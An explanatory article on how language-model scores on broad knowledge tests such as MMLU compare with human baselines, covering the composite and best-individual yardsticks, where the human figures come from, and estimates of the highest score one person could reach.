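# Language models outscoring every individual human on broad knowledge tests

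## What does it mean to outscore every individual human?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, and it can then answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because the training text covers nearly every field that people study, a model can attempt questions in nearly all of them.

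A broad knowledge test combines questions from many academic and professional fields into one total score, usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. On several of these tests, language models now reach scores that no one person plausibly could. That is a narrower claim than "better than humans", which has several meanings. A model can be better than humans in one of those senses and worse in another on the same test.

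### The make-up of MMLU

The running example here is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure what models learn from their training text. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, used for admission to American graduate schools, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics through high school geography and college chemistry to professional law, and include less common ones such as virology and security studies. A few fields appear at more than one level. High school psychology has questions like those in American Advanced Placement exams, while professional psychology uses practice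 questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. The test itself uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 per subject. The rest serve as worked examples and for adjusting a model's settings.

Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right (the chance level). In one college biology question, paraphrased here, 1 in 400 people has a cancer caused by a fully recessive gene variant, which does harm only in people who inherit two copies. Test-takers must work out what share of people carry the variant but should not expect the cancer, assuming the standard textbook model of how variants spread through a population (Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium). The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. If 1 in 400 people has two copies, the variant makes up 1 in 20 of all copies of the gene, so the share of people with exactly one copy is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400.

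Anyone who remembers a genetics course can do that in a minute or two. But the course doesn't help with the jurisprudence question about which principles, according to the political philosopher John Rawls, people would be least likely to choose if they did not know their own place in society.

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the results into one weighted average over all the subjects, which is what people normally mean by "the MMLU score". A subject with only 100 questions gets 0.7% of the weight if every question counts equally, and about 1.8% if all 57 subjects count equally.

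An average score doesn't show how knowledge is spread across subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had unusually broad knowledge but had mastered no subject. They suspected that people have mastered several subjects but have much less breadth. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the suspicion about people still matters, because uneven knowledge is why "the human score" on such a test can be any of several quite different numbers.

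### Four human yardsticks

Suppose a group of people all take the same test. Write p_i(s) for the accuracy of person i in subject s, and w_s for the weight of that subject, with the weights adding up to 1. Person i's total is then Σ_s w_s p_i(s), the weighted sum over subjects. Four human scores follow from these figures:

- The average person's score is the mean of everyone's totals.
- The best single person's score is the highest total that anyone reaches, max_i Σ_s w_s p_i(s).
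- The composite expert score takes the highest accuracy in each subject, whoever reached it, and adds those up: Σ_s w_s max_i p_i(s). No one person need have achieved it.
- The per-question best gives every question to whichever person answers that question best.

Two human figures have been published for MMLU. Crowd workers averaged 34.5%, and the estimated 89.8% for experts is a kind of composite, so neither figure is the highest total achieved by one person.

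The best single person can never score above the composite expert, and the proof takes two lines.

1. For any person i and any subject s, p_i(s) ≤ max_j p_j(s), since nobody beats the best accuracy in a subject.
2. Multiplying by w_s and adding over the subjects gives Σ_s w_s p_i(s) ≤ Σ_s w_s max_j p_j(s) for every person, and so for the person with the highest total.

The two scores are equal only if one person is top, or ties for top, in every subject that counts. The composite expert can never score above the per-question best, by the same argument applied to questions instead of subjects.

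### A physicist, a historian and a layperson

A small invented case shows how far apart the yardsticks can lie. Take a test that is half physics and half history.

| | Physics | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Historian | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Layperson | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Composite expert | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The average person scores 55%, the best single total is 65% and the composite is 90%. The model scores 75%, at least ten points above every person's total, but it trails the physicist in physics and the historian in history by 15 points each. It would therefore be accurate to report both that the model outscores every human who took the test and that a human outscores the model in each subject.

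The result depends on the mix of questions. If three quarters of them were physics, the physicist would total 77.5% and beat the model, although nobody's knowledge had changed. Adding subjects lowers the total score of a specialist, someone trained in one of the fields tested. With 57 equally weighted subjects, someone who scored 90% in one and 40% in the other 56 would total 40.9%. Real specialists would do better, because a physicist also learns mathematics and some astronomy, but the composite would stay at 90% however many fields the test had.

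The per-question best can't be calculated from the table alone. It is between 90% and 100%, depending on whether the historian and the layperson know the things that the physicist missed. If the three make mistakes independently of one another, it is about 96%. Some of that score would be luck. If ten people all guess on a four-option question, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them picks the right answer. So when someone works out the per-question best afterwards from single attempts by a large crowd, it gets close to 100% whatever the crowd knows.

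Computer scientists have long had names for the two sides of this gap. In *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues survey work on choosing between programs that solve hard computational problems. The "single best solver" is the program with the best overall record, and the "virtual best solver" is an imaginary one that always picks the right program for each problem. They write that the gap is large when different programs win on different problems and the winners on some do quite badly on others. The physicist and the historian likewise each do well on questions in their own field and badly on questions in the other's.

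Testers can run every language model on every question, so they can measure these gaps directly. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the best single model, the best model for each test set and the best model for each question. On the ten test sets where it covers 13 leading models of 2025, a plain average of the published scores gives 65.6% for GPT-5, the best single model, and 68.8% for a composite that takes the top model on each set. Models of that generation were much less specialised than people are. GPT-5 led or tied for the lead on seven of the ten sets, so the gap is about three points, against 25 in the invented case.

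Choosing the best model for each question gains much more. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that this method scores 11.4 to 37.2 points above the best single model on five benchmarks. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of this gain, at least on the one benchmark where the researchers checked. They collected ten answers per question from each of nine models and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were. The score from choosing the best model for each question changed little.

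### Cunningham's four definitions

The word "superhuman" has been used inconsistently, so readers have to work out which human score a system passed. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that IBM's Deep Blue faced Garry Kasparov at chess and IBM's Watson faced two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, while tests of language understanding tend to use a vaguely estimated "human baseline". This baseline is calculated differently even within SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of ten language tasks. It is the average of individual scores on a task about word senses, but a majority vote among several people on most of the others.

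Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives four definitions of beating humans, called weak, medium, strong and super-strong. All four use squared error, which suits questions with a numerical answer. If a hill is 100 metres high and someone guesses 90, the error is 10 and the squared error is 100. Each definition requires the computer's average squared error over the questions to be no larger than a human benchmark, and the definitions differ only in that benchmark. On a multiple-choice test, a wrong answer can count as an error of 1 and a right one as 0. Average squared error is then 1 minus accuracy, so "no more error than" becomes "at least as accurate as".

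| Definition | Human figure, in squared error | The same bar, in accuracy | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of everyone's errors | The mean of everyone's accuracies | Average person |
| Medium | The error of everyone's averaged answer | The accuracy of a vote | None of the four |
| Strong | The error of the person with the lowest error overall | The highest total accuracy of any one person | Best single person |
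| Super-strong | The error of whoever comes closest on each question | The accuracy of whoever does best on each question | Per-question best |

Three of the definitions carry over directly. The medium one needs a substitute, because nobody can average option A and option C, and the nearest equivalent is a group vote. Cunningham notes that either the medium or the strong bar can be the higher one, and this is also true with votes. Three people who are each right 60% of the time, independently, produce a correct majority 65% of the time, which is better than any of them does alone. In the physics and history example, again with independent errors, at least two of the three people are right on only 56% of the questions, while the physicist and the historian each get 65% alone. The vote does worse there because each question has only one specialist, and the other two people mostly do not know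 the answer.

When answers are numbers, the error of the averaged answer is never larger than the average error, so the medium bar is always at least as hard as the weak one. This is not guaranteed for votes. If three people are each independently right 40% of the time, and all their wrong answers fall on the same tempting option, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Averaged numbers can also beat even the super-strong bar. Guesses of 90 and 110 for the hill average to the correct 100, which neither person said. A vote never picks an option that nobody chose, so on a multiple-choice test no vote can beat the per-question best.

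Cunningham's list doesn't include the composite expert, which falls between strong and super-strong. A good deal of confusion about test scores comes from the range between those two levels. The model in the example meets the weak, medium and strong definitions but not the composite or super-strong ones. Cunningham thought the super-strong case was the most interesting, and argued that a program trained only to imitate people can quite easily meet the other three definitions by evening out people's mistakes and combining their specialities.

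The claim that language models outscore every individual human belongs to the strong level. To meet it, a model's total score on the whole test must be higher than the best single person's, though Cunningham's definition would also accept a tie. This bar is much higher than the one in Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), *A Definition of AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence by the abilities of a well-educated adult and expressly rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. It is lower than the bar of matching a specialist in every field.

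Theoretical work also uses the strong definition, under the name "transcendence". In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model "transcends" its sources when its average reward on a test is strictly greater than that of every individual expert whose data it was trained on. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep that definition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and give the everyday example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well.

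The transcendence papers compare a model with the best of a known list of experts, but a claim about every individual human covers everyone alive, and hardly any of them have taken the test. No person can outscore a composite expert made from the best human score in each subject, so a model that beat this composite would outscore everyone, and nobody would have to find the best person. However, the published expert figure for MMLU is based on strong candidates, at the 95th percentile where exam data exist, rather than on the true maximum in each subject. A person who did better than that in every subject would beat it. If a model scores below the true composite, whether it outscores every person depends on how well one person can do outside the fields they trained in.

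## Where do the human scores on broad tests come from?

Hardly anyone has taken a whole broad knowledge test. The human scores reported beside a model's score come instead from online crowd workers, ordinary exam results, or students who each answered the questions in their own subject. Some of these scores are partly guesswork, and the highest ones nearly always combine the work of many people.

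### MMLU's crowd workers and its imaginary expert

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the lower of MMLU's two human scores, 34.5%, by testing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They describe the workers as unspecialised, so the score shows how people do when nobody has chosen them for their training. It is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 34.5% means knowing about 13% of the answers. This is only a rough estimate, because real test-takers can also rule out a silly option or fall for a tempting one.

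Test-takers' motivation may also affect their scores. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues found that the makers of two well-known sets of language tests had paid their human test-takers between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, though some makers did not report a rate. They suspected that low pay had lowered some human scores, but they did not measure its effect.

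The higher MMLU figure, 89.8%, is an estimate. Where Hendrycks and colleagues could find results for the exams behind their questions, they used the accuracy of the candidate at the 95th percentile. For the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the source of MMLU's professional medicine questions, this is about 87%. Otherwise, they made what they call "an educated guess". Some subjects have no obvious exam, such as global facts (for example, poverty statistics for different countries) and predicting what most people would find morally acceptable.

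So nobody scored 89.8% on MMLU. The 95th-percentile scores on the medical and legal exams came from different people. If results on different exams were independent, only one in 8,000 people who sat three of them would reach the 95th percentile in all three. People who do well in one exam tend to do well in others, but very few people have prepared for even two of the professional exams on the list, and MMLU has 57 subjects.

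In any subject with real exam data, one candidate in twenty does at least as well as the estimate, so it isn't a ceiling on human scores. The guesses for the other subjects could be too high or too low. If they covered half the test and were five points too high on average, the total would be 2.5 points too high.

These details are easy to lose when other researchers copy the number. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's language model Gopher, lists the 89.8% in a table of MMLU results as "Average human expert performance". The number is an average over subjects and represents candidates in the top 5%, but most readers would take the label to mean the score of an average expert. The note under the table explains that the figure comes from exam results for each task, but doesn't mention the guesses. The row for crowd workers is labelled "Average human rater", so the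 two human scores look like results from two groups of people who took the same test.

### Exam records and student volunteers

Later broad tests got their human figures in similar ways. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions from university entrance exams, law and civil service exams and mathematics competitions, some in Chinese and some in English. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) has about 11,500 university-level questions in 30 subjects, nearly all with an image such as a chart, a medical scan or a sheet of music. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a Korean counterpart to MMLU, with 35,030 questions in 45 subjects, all from Korean exams.

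| Test | Lower human figure | Higher human figure | People behind the higher figure | What each of them answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% | 89.8% | Exam candidates at the 95th percentile, plus guesses | Their own exam |
| AGIEval | 67% | 91% | Mostly the top 1% of exam candidates | Their own exam |
| MMMU | 76.2% | 88.6% | The best of three students in each subject | 30 questions |
| KMMLU | 62.6% | 80% | Candidates who just pass | Their own exam |

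None of these figures is one person's total over all the subjects.

For AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues took the scores of average and top candidates on the American and Chinese entrance exams and rescaled them to a maximum of 100. For other parts of the test, they reused human results from earlier publications. The top scores represent the best 1% of candidates on most exams, but the best 10% on the Chinese lawyers' exam. Probably no candidate has sat all the exams, since they include both the Chinese lawyers' exam and the admission test for American law schools.

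The AGIEval figures are also less detailed than they look. All three sections of the law school test have the same human scores, 56 and 91, which suggests that one result for the whole exam was used for all three. Both SAT sections have 66 and 94, as does a version of the English section with the reading passages removed, which no candidate took. A rescaled exam score is also not quite the same as accuracy. The lowest possible SAT score, for instance, is 400 out of 1,600, a quarter of full marks. Zhong and colleagues call the human figures a useful approximation that doesn't cover the full range of candidates' skills.

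KMMLU has unusually good records of human scores. Son and colleagues found the accuracy of real candidates for about 90% of its exams, with an average of 62.6%. About 70% of the questions come from exams that require at least two years of work experience, and a few exams require nine, so the candidates were mostly not members of the general public. They also had a strong incentive to do well, since many were trying to get a licence.

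The 62.6% human average is hard to compare with model scores because it describes the whole collection of 243,777 questions. Son and colleagues built the test from the questions that candidates got wrong most often, so the human average on the test itself should be lower. The same problem affects the minimum they suggest for an expert on KMMLU, roughly 80%, which they base on the pass mark of most of the licensing exams. Somebody who gets 80% on a whole exam will usually get less than that on its hardest questions. Son and colleagues also warn against direct comparison because some groups of candidates are more professional than others. They wanted to test people themselves but could not afford it.

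### How much of a "best expert" is luck?

MMMU is the only test in the table whose makers recruited people with the right training. Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each subject, and gave each one the 30 questions in their own subject from a 900-question part of the test. The students could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. The published scores are 76.2% for the "worst" expert, 82.6% for the "medium" one and 88.6% for the "best".

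The best-expert score appears to be a composite that combines the results of the top scorer among the three students in each subject. No student saw more than 30 of the 900 questions, so it isn't one person's score on the whole test.

Luck also has a large effect when each person answers only 30 questions. If all 90 students had an 82.5% chance of getting any question right, the top score in a group of three would still average about 88%, the middle one about 83% and the bottom one between 76% and 77%. These averages are almost the same as those Yue and colleagues published. The match doesn't prove that the students were equally good. Real students vary in ability, and real questions vary in difficulty, which somewhat reduces the effect of luck. But the top scorers on a short test are partly lucky, so the same students would probably average less than 88.6% on new questions.

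### Collections with gaps, and an exam with no human total

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, reports scores for both the average and the best human rater. The best rater on one task may not be the best on another, so an average of the best scores is again a composite. Some tasks have no human scores, so there can't be a human total for the whole collection. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how other researchers cut BIG-bench down to a harder set of 23 tasks, BIG-Bench Hard. They removed the tasks without human scores and those on which the best model had already beaten the average rater, so the average rater started ahead on all 23. A later lead for models on this set does show progress, but the initial human lead is weak evidence of how people and models compared on BIG-bench as a whole.

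Humanity's Last Exam, a more recent test of very hard questions from many fields, has no published human total. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the exam's makers as writing that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers. Since no group of experts has a total on the exam, "expert-level" must refer to the difficulty of the questions. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that readers should be sceptical of claims about human-like knowledge, because the people who gain most from such claims are often the ones making them. Whatever their motives, a model's score on this exam can be compared only with an estimate of what a person would get.

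### Splitting a test by expertise or at random

Whether dividing the questions among people produces a composite score depends on who gets which questions. In the invented physics and history test from the previous section, the physicist and the historian would each score 65% on the whole test. If the test makers gave the physics questions to the physicist and the history questions to the historian, they would report a human score of 90%. If they shuffled the questions and gave each person a random half, they would report about 65%.

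In general, if person a(s) answers subject s, the reported human score is Σ_s w_s p_{a(s)}(s), in the same notation as before. If a(s) is always the strongest person in that subject, this is the composite expert score. If each question goes to a person chosen at random, the expected accuracy in subject s is the mean of everyone's p_i(s). The weighted sum over subjects is then the mean of everyone's total scores, which is the average person's score.

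*RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, used the random method. It recruited 24 adults without requiring special expertise, gave each a random 100 of the 640 questions, and averaged the results for each question, with just under four answers per question. This is a fair way to estimate the average of such a group, but it is much less useful for finding the best person in it. A score on 100 questions can easily be ten points away from what the same person would get on all 640, and the highest of 24 such scores is likely to be above what that person would get on the full test.

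### Why so few people take a whole test

Length is the obvious obstacle to having one person take a whole test. At one minute per question, MMLU's 14,079 test questions would take 235 hours, or almost six working weeks, and KMMLU would take 584 hours. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even MMLU's smallest subjects have 100 questions each, more than most exams for people.

The cost depends on who does the work. At $23.75 an hour, the highest rate Tedeschi and colleagues found, one fast run through MMLU would cost about $5,600. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a well-reported expert comparison, in which biologists earn $200 an hour and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. At those rates, one person would need 1,760 hours for MMLU, close to a full working year, at a cost of about $350,000. Most MMLU questions don't need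 that much thought, so the real cost would probably lie between the two.

Anybody who did this for weeks would also get tired and bored, which would affect their score, and they might learn some of the answers between sessions. It also isn't clear whom to ask. Crowd workers are easy to find, and universities can supply specialists, but there is no register of people who know a fair amount about virology, accounting, law and moral philosophy.

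Still, length can't be the whole explanation, because nobody has to answer every question. A person's score on a thousand randomly chosen MMLU questions would usually be within about three points of their score on the full test, and answering them would take about 17 hours at a minute each. *PsycheMME* (2026), a test about understanding social behaviour in videos, gave five people the same 300 randomly chosen questions, and all five scores are public: 86.7%, 86.3%, 84.7%, 84.3% and 84.3%. The best score is 1.4 points above the average of 85.3%. With 300 questions, each score has a margin of about four points, so another set of questions could easily produce a different top scorer.

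The choice of five people matters less for questions about everyday social life than for questions about law and chemistry. But the same method would work for a broad knowledge test. Test makers have probably not used it much because they wanted to compare models with experts, and a group of specialists is more useful for that than one generalist.

### What better human comparisons would report

Many tests have no human comparison. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model tests from leading conferences. Only 32.4% of the articles compared the results with a human score, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

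The human scores that do exist often have basic faults. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed them in a 2025 position paper on human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei also co-wrote, lists the main problems from that review: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimates of uncertainty.

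On one of the yes/no tasks in SuperGLUE, for example, the human score of 89.0% comes from only 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while models answered all of it, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. The best of the five leading models scored 92.4%. With a sample of 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points, so the model's 3.4-point lead could be due to which questions the people happened to get.

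McCaslin and colleagues wrote their STREAM standard after consulting 23 experts. It covers reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, but most of its rules on human scores would suit any test. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of people tested and their qualifications, including their exact fields if the report calls them experts;
- suitable summary statistics for their performance;
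- the time they had and the resources they could use, such as the internet.

For full credit, a report should also explain how the testers recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question took and how uncertain the scores are. It should disclose any important difference between the human test and the model's test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of people answering only the questions that match their expertise. From that disclosure, readers would know that the human score is a composite. MMLU's 89.8% could not meet the standard, because there was no group of test-takers to describe. Scores need only be reported as summary statistics such as the mean, however, so a report could meet the standard fully without giving any one person's total.

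Leaving out human scores can also change how a result looks. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three companies' spring 2025 reports against STREAM. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison was uneven on a virology test, where the experts had to find every correct option but the model had to pick just one.

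Romero and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative to testing more people. They start with questions that large groups have already answered, such as those in international school tests, and ask a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would get each one right. They convert that share, p, into a difficulty level, −log_B(p). If B is 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. This could put many tests on a common scale, but it relies on a language model's estimates of how people would do on questions most of them have never seen. The method also can't give any individual's total score. If one person in a thousand can answer a question about Korean building regulations and one in a thousand can answer one about gene regulation, we can't tell from those shares whether they are the same people.

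That requires researchers to test people individually on the same questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes something similar. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. Each person would get an overall score for each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and researchers could then report what percentage of people the system beats.

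The same design would work for academic subjects, although a representative sample of a thousand adults would include very few people with unusually broad knowledge. Burnell and colleagues consider a stricter test, in which a system must match or beat the sample's top scorer on every ability, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate. A claim that a model outscores every individual human also depends on a maximum.

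## How high could one person score?

No one person's full MMLU score is on record, so the highest individual score has to be estimated. The simplest way is to guess how well someone would do in each subject and average the guesses. Some of the guesses below are disputable, but readers can substitute their own and recalculate the average.

### A specialist, a doctor and a generalist

Suppose all 57 subjects count equally. A well-read specialist might score 90% in five subjects close to their own field, 65% in fifteen they have read about or once studied, and 40% in the other 37. Their average would be (5 × 90 + 15 × 65 + 37 × 40) / 57, or about 51%.

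| | Strong subjects | Middling subjects | Weak subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read specialist | 5 at 90% | 15 at 65% | 37 at 40% | 51% |
| Well-read doctor | 10 at 90% | 15 at 65% | 32 at 40% | 55% |
| Extraordinary generalist | 15 at 90% | 25 at 75% | 17 at 55% | 73% |

Someone who scores 40% in a subject by guessing blindly whenever they don't know the answer knows one answer in five. A score of 40% is slightly better than the 34.5% average of MMLU's crowd workers, and seems fair for a well-educated person. The generalist scores 55% in their weakest subjects, which requires knowing two answers in five. That is a lot to expect when the list includes virology, econometrics, abstract algebra and professional accounting.

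The doctor does better than the other specialist because MMLU's subjects overlap. Ten cover medicine or biology, including anatomy, nutrition and virology. Fourteen are high school subjects, so someone who remembers school well may score above 40% in many of them.

The weak subjects have the most influence on the total because there are so many of them. If the specialist scored 50% instead of 40% in the weakest 37 subjects, the total would rise by 6.5 points. Perfect scores in the best five would add less than one point.

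A total of 90% looks out of reach for someone who scores 95% in twenty subjects, because they would need about 87% in the other 37. That is the 95th-percentile score on the American medical licensing exam, which candidates spend years preparing for.

### The same people when every question counts equally

Testers often count every question equally instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU*, a public record of how 150 models answered the test, has 14,042 questions, 37 fewer than the original paper reports. Professional law has 1,534 of them, so it makes up 10.9% of the total score, rather than the 1.8% it would if every subject counted equally.

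Two hypothetical specialists, a lawyer and a mathematician, each score 90% on five subjects, 65% on fifteen and 40% on the other 37. The lawyer's best five are professional law, international law, jurisprudence, high school government and politics, and US foreign policy, and the next fifteen include history, ethics and psychology. The mathematician's best five are four mathematics subjects and statistics, and the next fifteen include physics, computer science and chemistry.

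| | Questions at 90% | Questions at 65% | Questions at 40% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 2,056 | 4,606 | 7,380 | 55.5% |
| Mathematician | 1,064 | 2,141 | 10,837 | 47.6% |

The lawyer scores eight points higher, although both would get 51% if subjects counted equally. The generalist's total has a wider range, from 65% if their strongest subjects have the fewest questions to 81% if they have the most.

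The second-largest subject is moral scenarios, with 895 questions about whether most people would find certain actions wrong. Answering them doesn't require a degree, and a specialist who scored 80% on them instead of 40% would gain 2.5 points overall.

### Does knowledge of one field go with knowledge of another?

The generalist in the first table may not exist. If people who know a lot of chemistry also tend to know a lot of law, a few people will be near the top in almost everything, but such people will be extremely rare if the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated. Psychologists measure how closely they are related with a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

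In *Assessing individual differences in knowledge*, Rolfhus and Ackerman (1999) gave 141 undergraduates tests in 20 academic subjects. Students who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A general factor, which summarizes this tendency statistically, accounted for about half of the variance in knowledge (the usual measure of how much people differ). If the factor accounted for exactly half of the variance in every test, and nothing else linked the tests, any two would correlate at .5.

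A German test gave much lower correlations. Rusche and Ziegler (2023), in *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge*, tested 1,450 people online on school subjects and everyday topics such as sport. The final version has 16 categories, and the median correlation between them was .19. The correlations ranged from .01, between chemistry and modern literature, to .52, between chemistry and physics.

These correlations are probably too low. Each person answered only three questions per category, and Rusche and Ziegler filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates. Scores on such short tests are noisy, which weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √(r_a × r_b), where r_a and r_b are the reliabilities of the two tests on a scale from 0 to 1. If both were .5, a correlation of .19 would become .38.

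Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm (2019), in *On the dimensionality of crystallized intelligence*, concluded that the number of dimensions found in knowledge depends heavily on the people and questions sampled. They used a smartphone app to give 1,117 people of varied age and ability random questions from a pool of 4,050 in 34 fields. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether knowledge has one dimension, three or six. Steger and colleagues found patterns that matched these rival accounts, depending on how many components they looked for. Estimates from students, or from quiz-like questions, may therefore not carry over to a test that includes professional law and accounting.

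Science seems to be partly separate from other knowledge. In the German data, the general factor correlated .86 with the humanities but only .55 with science. A third of MMLU's subjects are in science, technology and mathematics, so someone outstanding at history, art and politics can't count on doing well on that third.

High intelligence doesn't guarantee broad knowledge either. Rusche and Ziegler tested 415 members of Mensa, a society for people with an IQ of at least 130, and 1,035 other people. The Mensa members did significantly better in science and in civics, which includes history and politics, but not in the humanities.

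Newer evidence supports a strong general factor but also shows how much a person's knowledge of individual facts depends on their experiences. *Book smarts and life smarts are driven by the exact same intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 348 German adults aged 30 to 40, led by the psychologist Elisa Altgassen. The participants answered 60 questions on school subjects and 66 on things people usually learn elsewhere, such as agriculture and modern technology. The results on both sets were consistent with a single underlying ability. However, people who had taken a desktop computer apart were much more likely to know the name of its central processing unit, even after the researchers allowed for overall ability, and nobody has time for every such experience.

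Interests also make knowledge uneven. Project Talent surveyed American high school students in 1960. Its general information test had simple questions on more than 30 topics, according to AIR, the research institute behind the project. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) analysed data from about 375,000 of the students, at 1,300 schools, covering eleven fields, some of them recreational. In ten of the eleven, the link between interest and knowledge was stronger among students from better-off families, and it remained so after they controlled for general intelligence. Students with more opportunities to learn seem to have used them mainly for subjects they liked. This sample is by far the largest, but teenagers have had little time to specialise or to acquire unusually broad knowledge.

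### What a strong general factor would do to the estimate

A rough model shows how much the correlations matter. Assume that the average adult scores 40% in every subject, that scores in each subject follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, and that every pair of subjects has the same correlation, ρ. The standard deviation of people's totals over 57 equally weighted subjects is then

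σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/57).

If the subjects are unrelated, each person's good and bad subjects mostly cancel out, and nearly everyone's total is close to 40%. With a strong general factor they don't cancel, because the same people are good at most things, so the totals spread out. On a bell curve, only one person in a million is more than about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. That person would get the following totals:

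| Correlation between subjects | If σ is 10 points | If σ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 49% |
| .19 | 61% | 72% |
| .38 | 70% | 85% |
| .5 | 74% | 91% |

The wider spread is probably more accurate for a single subject, since it means one adult in a thousand scores at least 86%. So if knowledge in different fields correlates at .5, the 73% estimate for the extraordinary generalist could be much too low.

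But the model is least reliable for the highest scores. With σ at 15 and a correlation of .5, the best of eight billion people would score 108%, which is impossible. Real scores probably level off well below 100%. Most of the questions a top scorer would still miss in subjects such as law, medicine and accounting are ones that people learn to answer through professional training, and nobody has time to train for all these professions. General knowledge tests contain few such questions, so they may overstate how well broad knowledge carries over to professional questions.

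It seems reasonable to guess that the best individual would score between 70% and 85%. A score of 90% is hard to rule out by statistics alone, but it would require near-specialist knowledge of nearly every subject.

### Quiz champions and quiz bowl players

If anyone has the breadth to reach the top of that range, it may well be a quiz champion. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players in *Jeopardy!* history. The match is weak evidence about breadth because it lasted only a few dozen questions (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024, *Do great minds think alike?*) and *Jeopardy!* also rewards fast buzzing and good betting.

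Gor and colleagues used quiz bowl, a trivia game popular at American schools and universities, for a much larger comparison. Each question is a series of clues, typically five, starting with the hardest and ending with a giveaway. They collected more than 300,000 answers from 155 experienced players and about 70 computer systems.

Even this study has little data on individuals. Most of the players answered only a few dozen questions, and just five answered more than 1,500. Gor and colleagues therefore combined players of similar skill into groups of five, ten or fifteen, and took the majority answer when several members had answered the same question. Fifteen of the 20 human competitors in the analysis are these groups, so their scores are not individual scores.

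Their statistical method, CAIMIRA, doesn't reduce a player's ability to one number. It gives each player or system a skill s_k on several dimensions, and gives each question a difficulty d_k and a relevance r_k on the same dimensions. The relevances add up to 1. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = Σ_k r_k (s_k − d_k).

So a player who is weak in science loses little on a history question, because science has low relevance to it. Five dimensions were enough, since adding more barely improved the predictions. Some of the five correspond to subjects, such as scientific facts, while others relate more to how a question describes its answer.

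Large models often beat people on questions about historical events, and GPT-4o beat individual players on moderately difficult science questions. People did best when the clues described something indirectly and avoided names. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on complex questions of this sort, so some of the human advantage may have come from answering in groups. Gor and colleagues warn against calling the models' performance superhuman. The questions have been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

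In 2024, models were already beating individual quiz players on some kinds of question, even though the players were enthusiasts with much wider general knowledge than most people. But quiz bowl has few questions like those in a bar or accounting exam, and a player's results can't be converted into an MMLU score.

In an older comparison with casual quiz players, the online company Water Cooler Trivia gave 156 of its questions to GPT-3, which got 73% right. The average user got 52%, but 37% of participants had scored above 73% on their most recent quiz. Some of them probably got lucky or had easy questions. The users had also chosen to play, so they may know more trivia than the average person.

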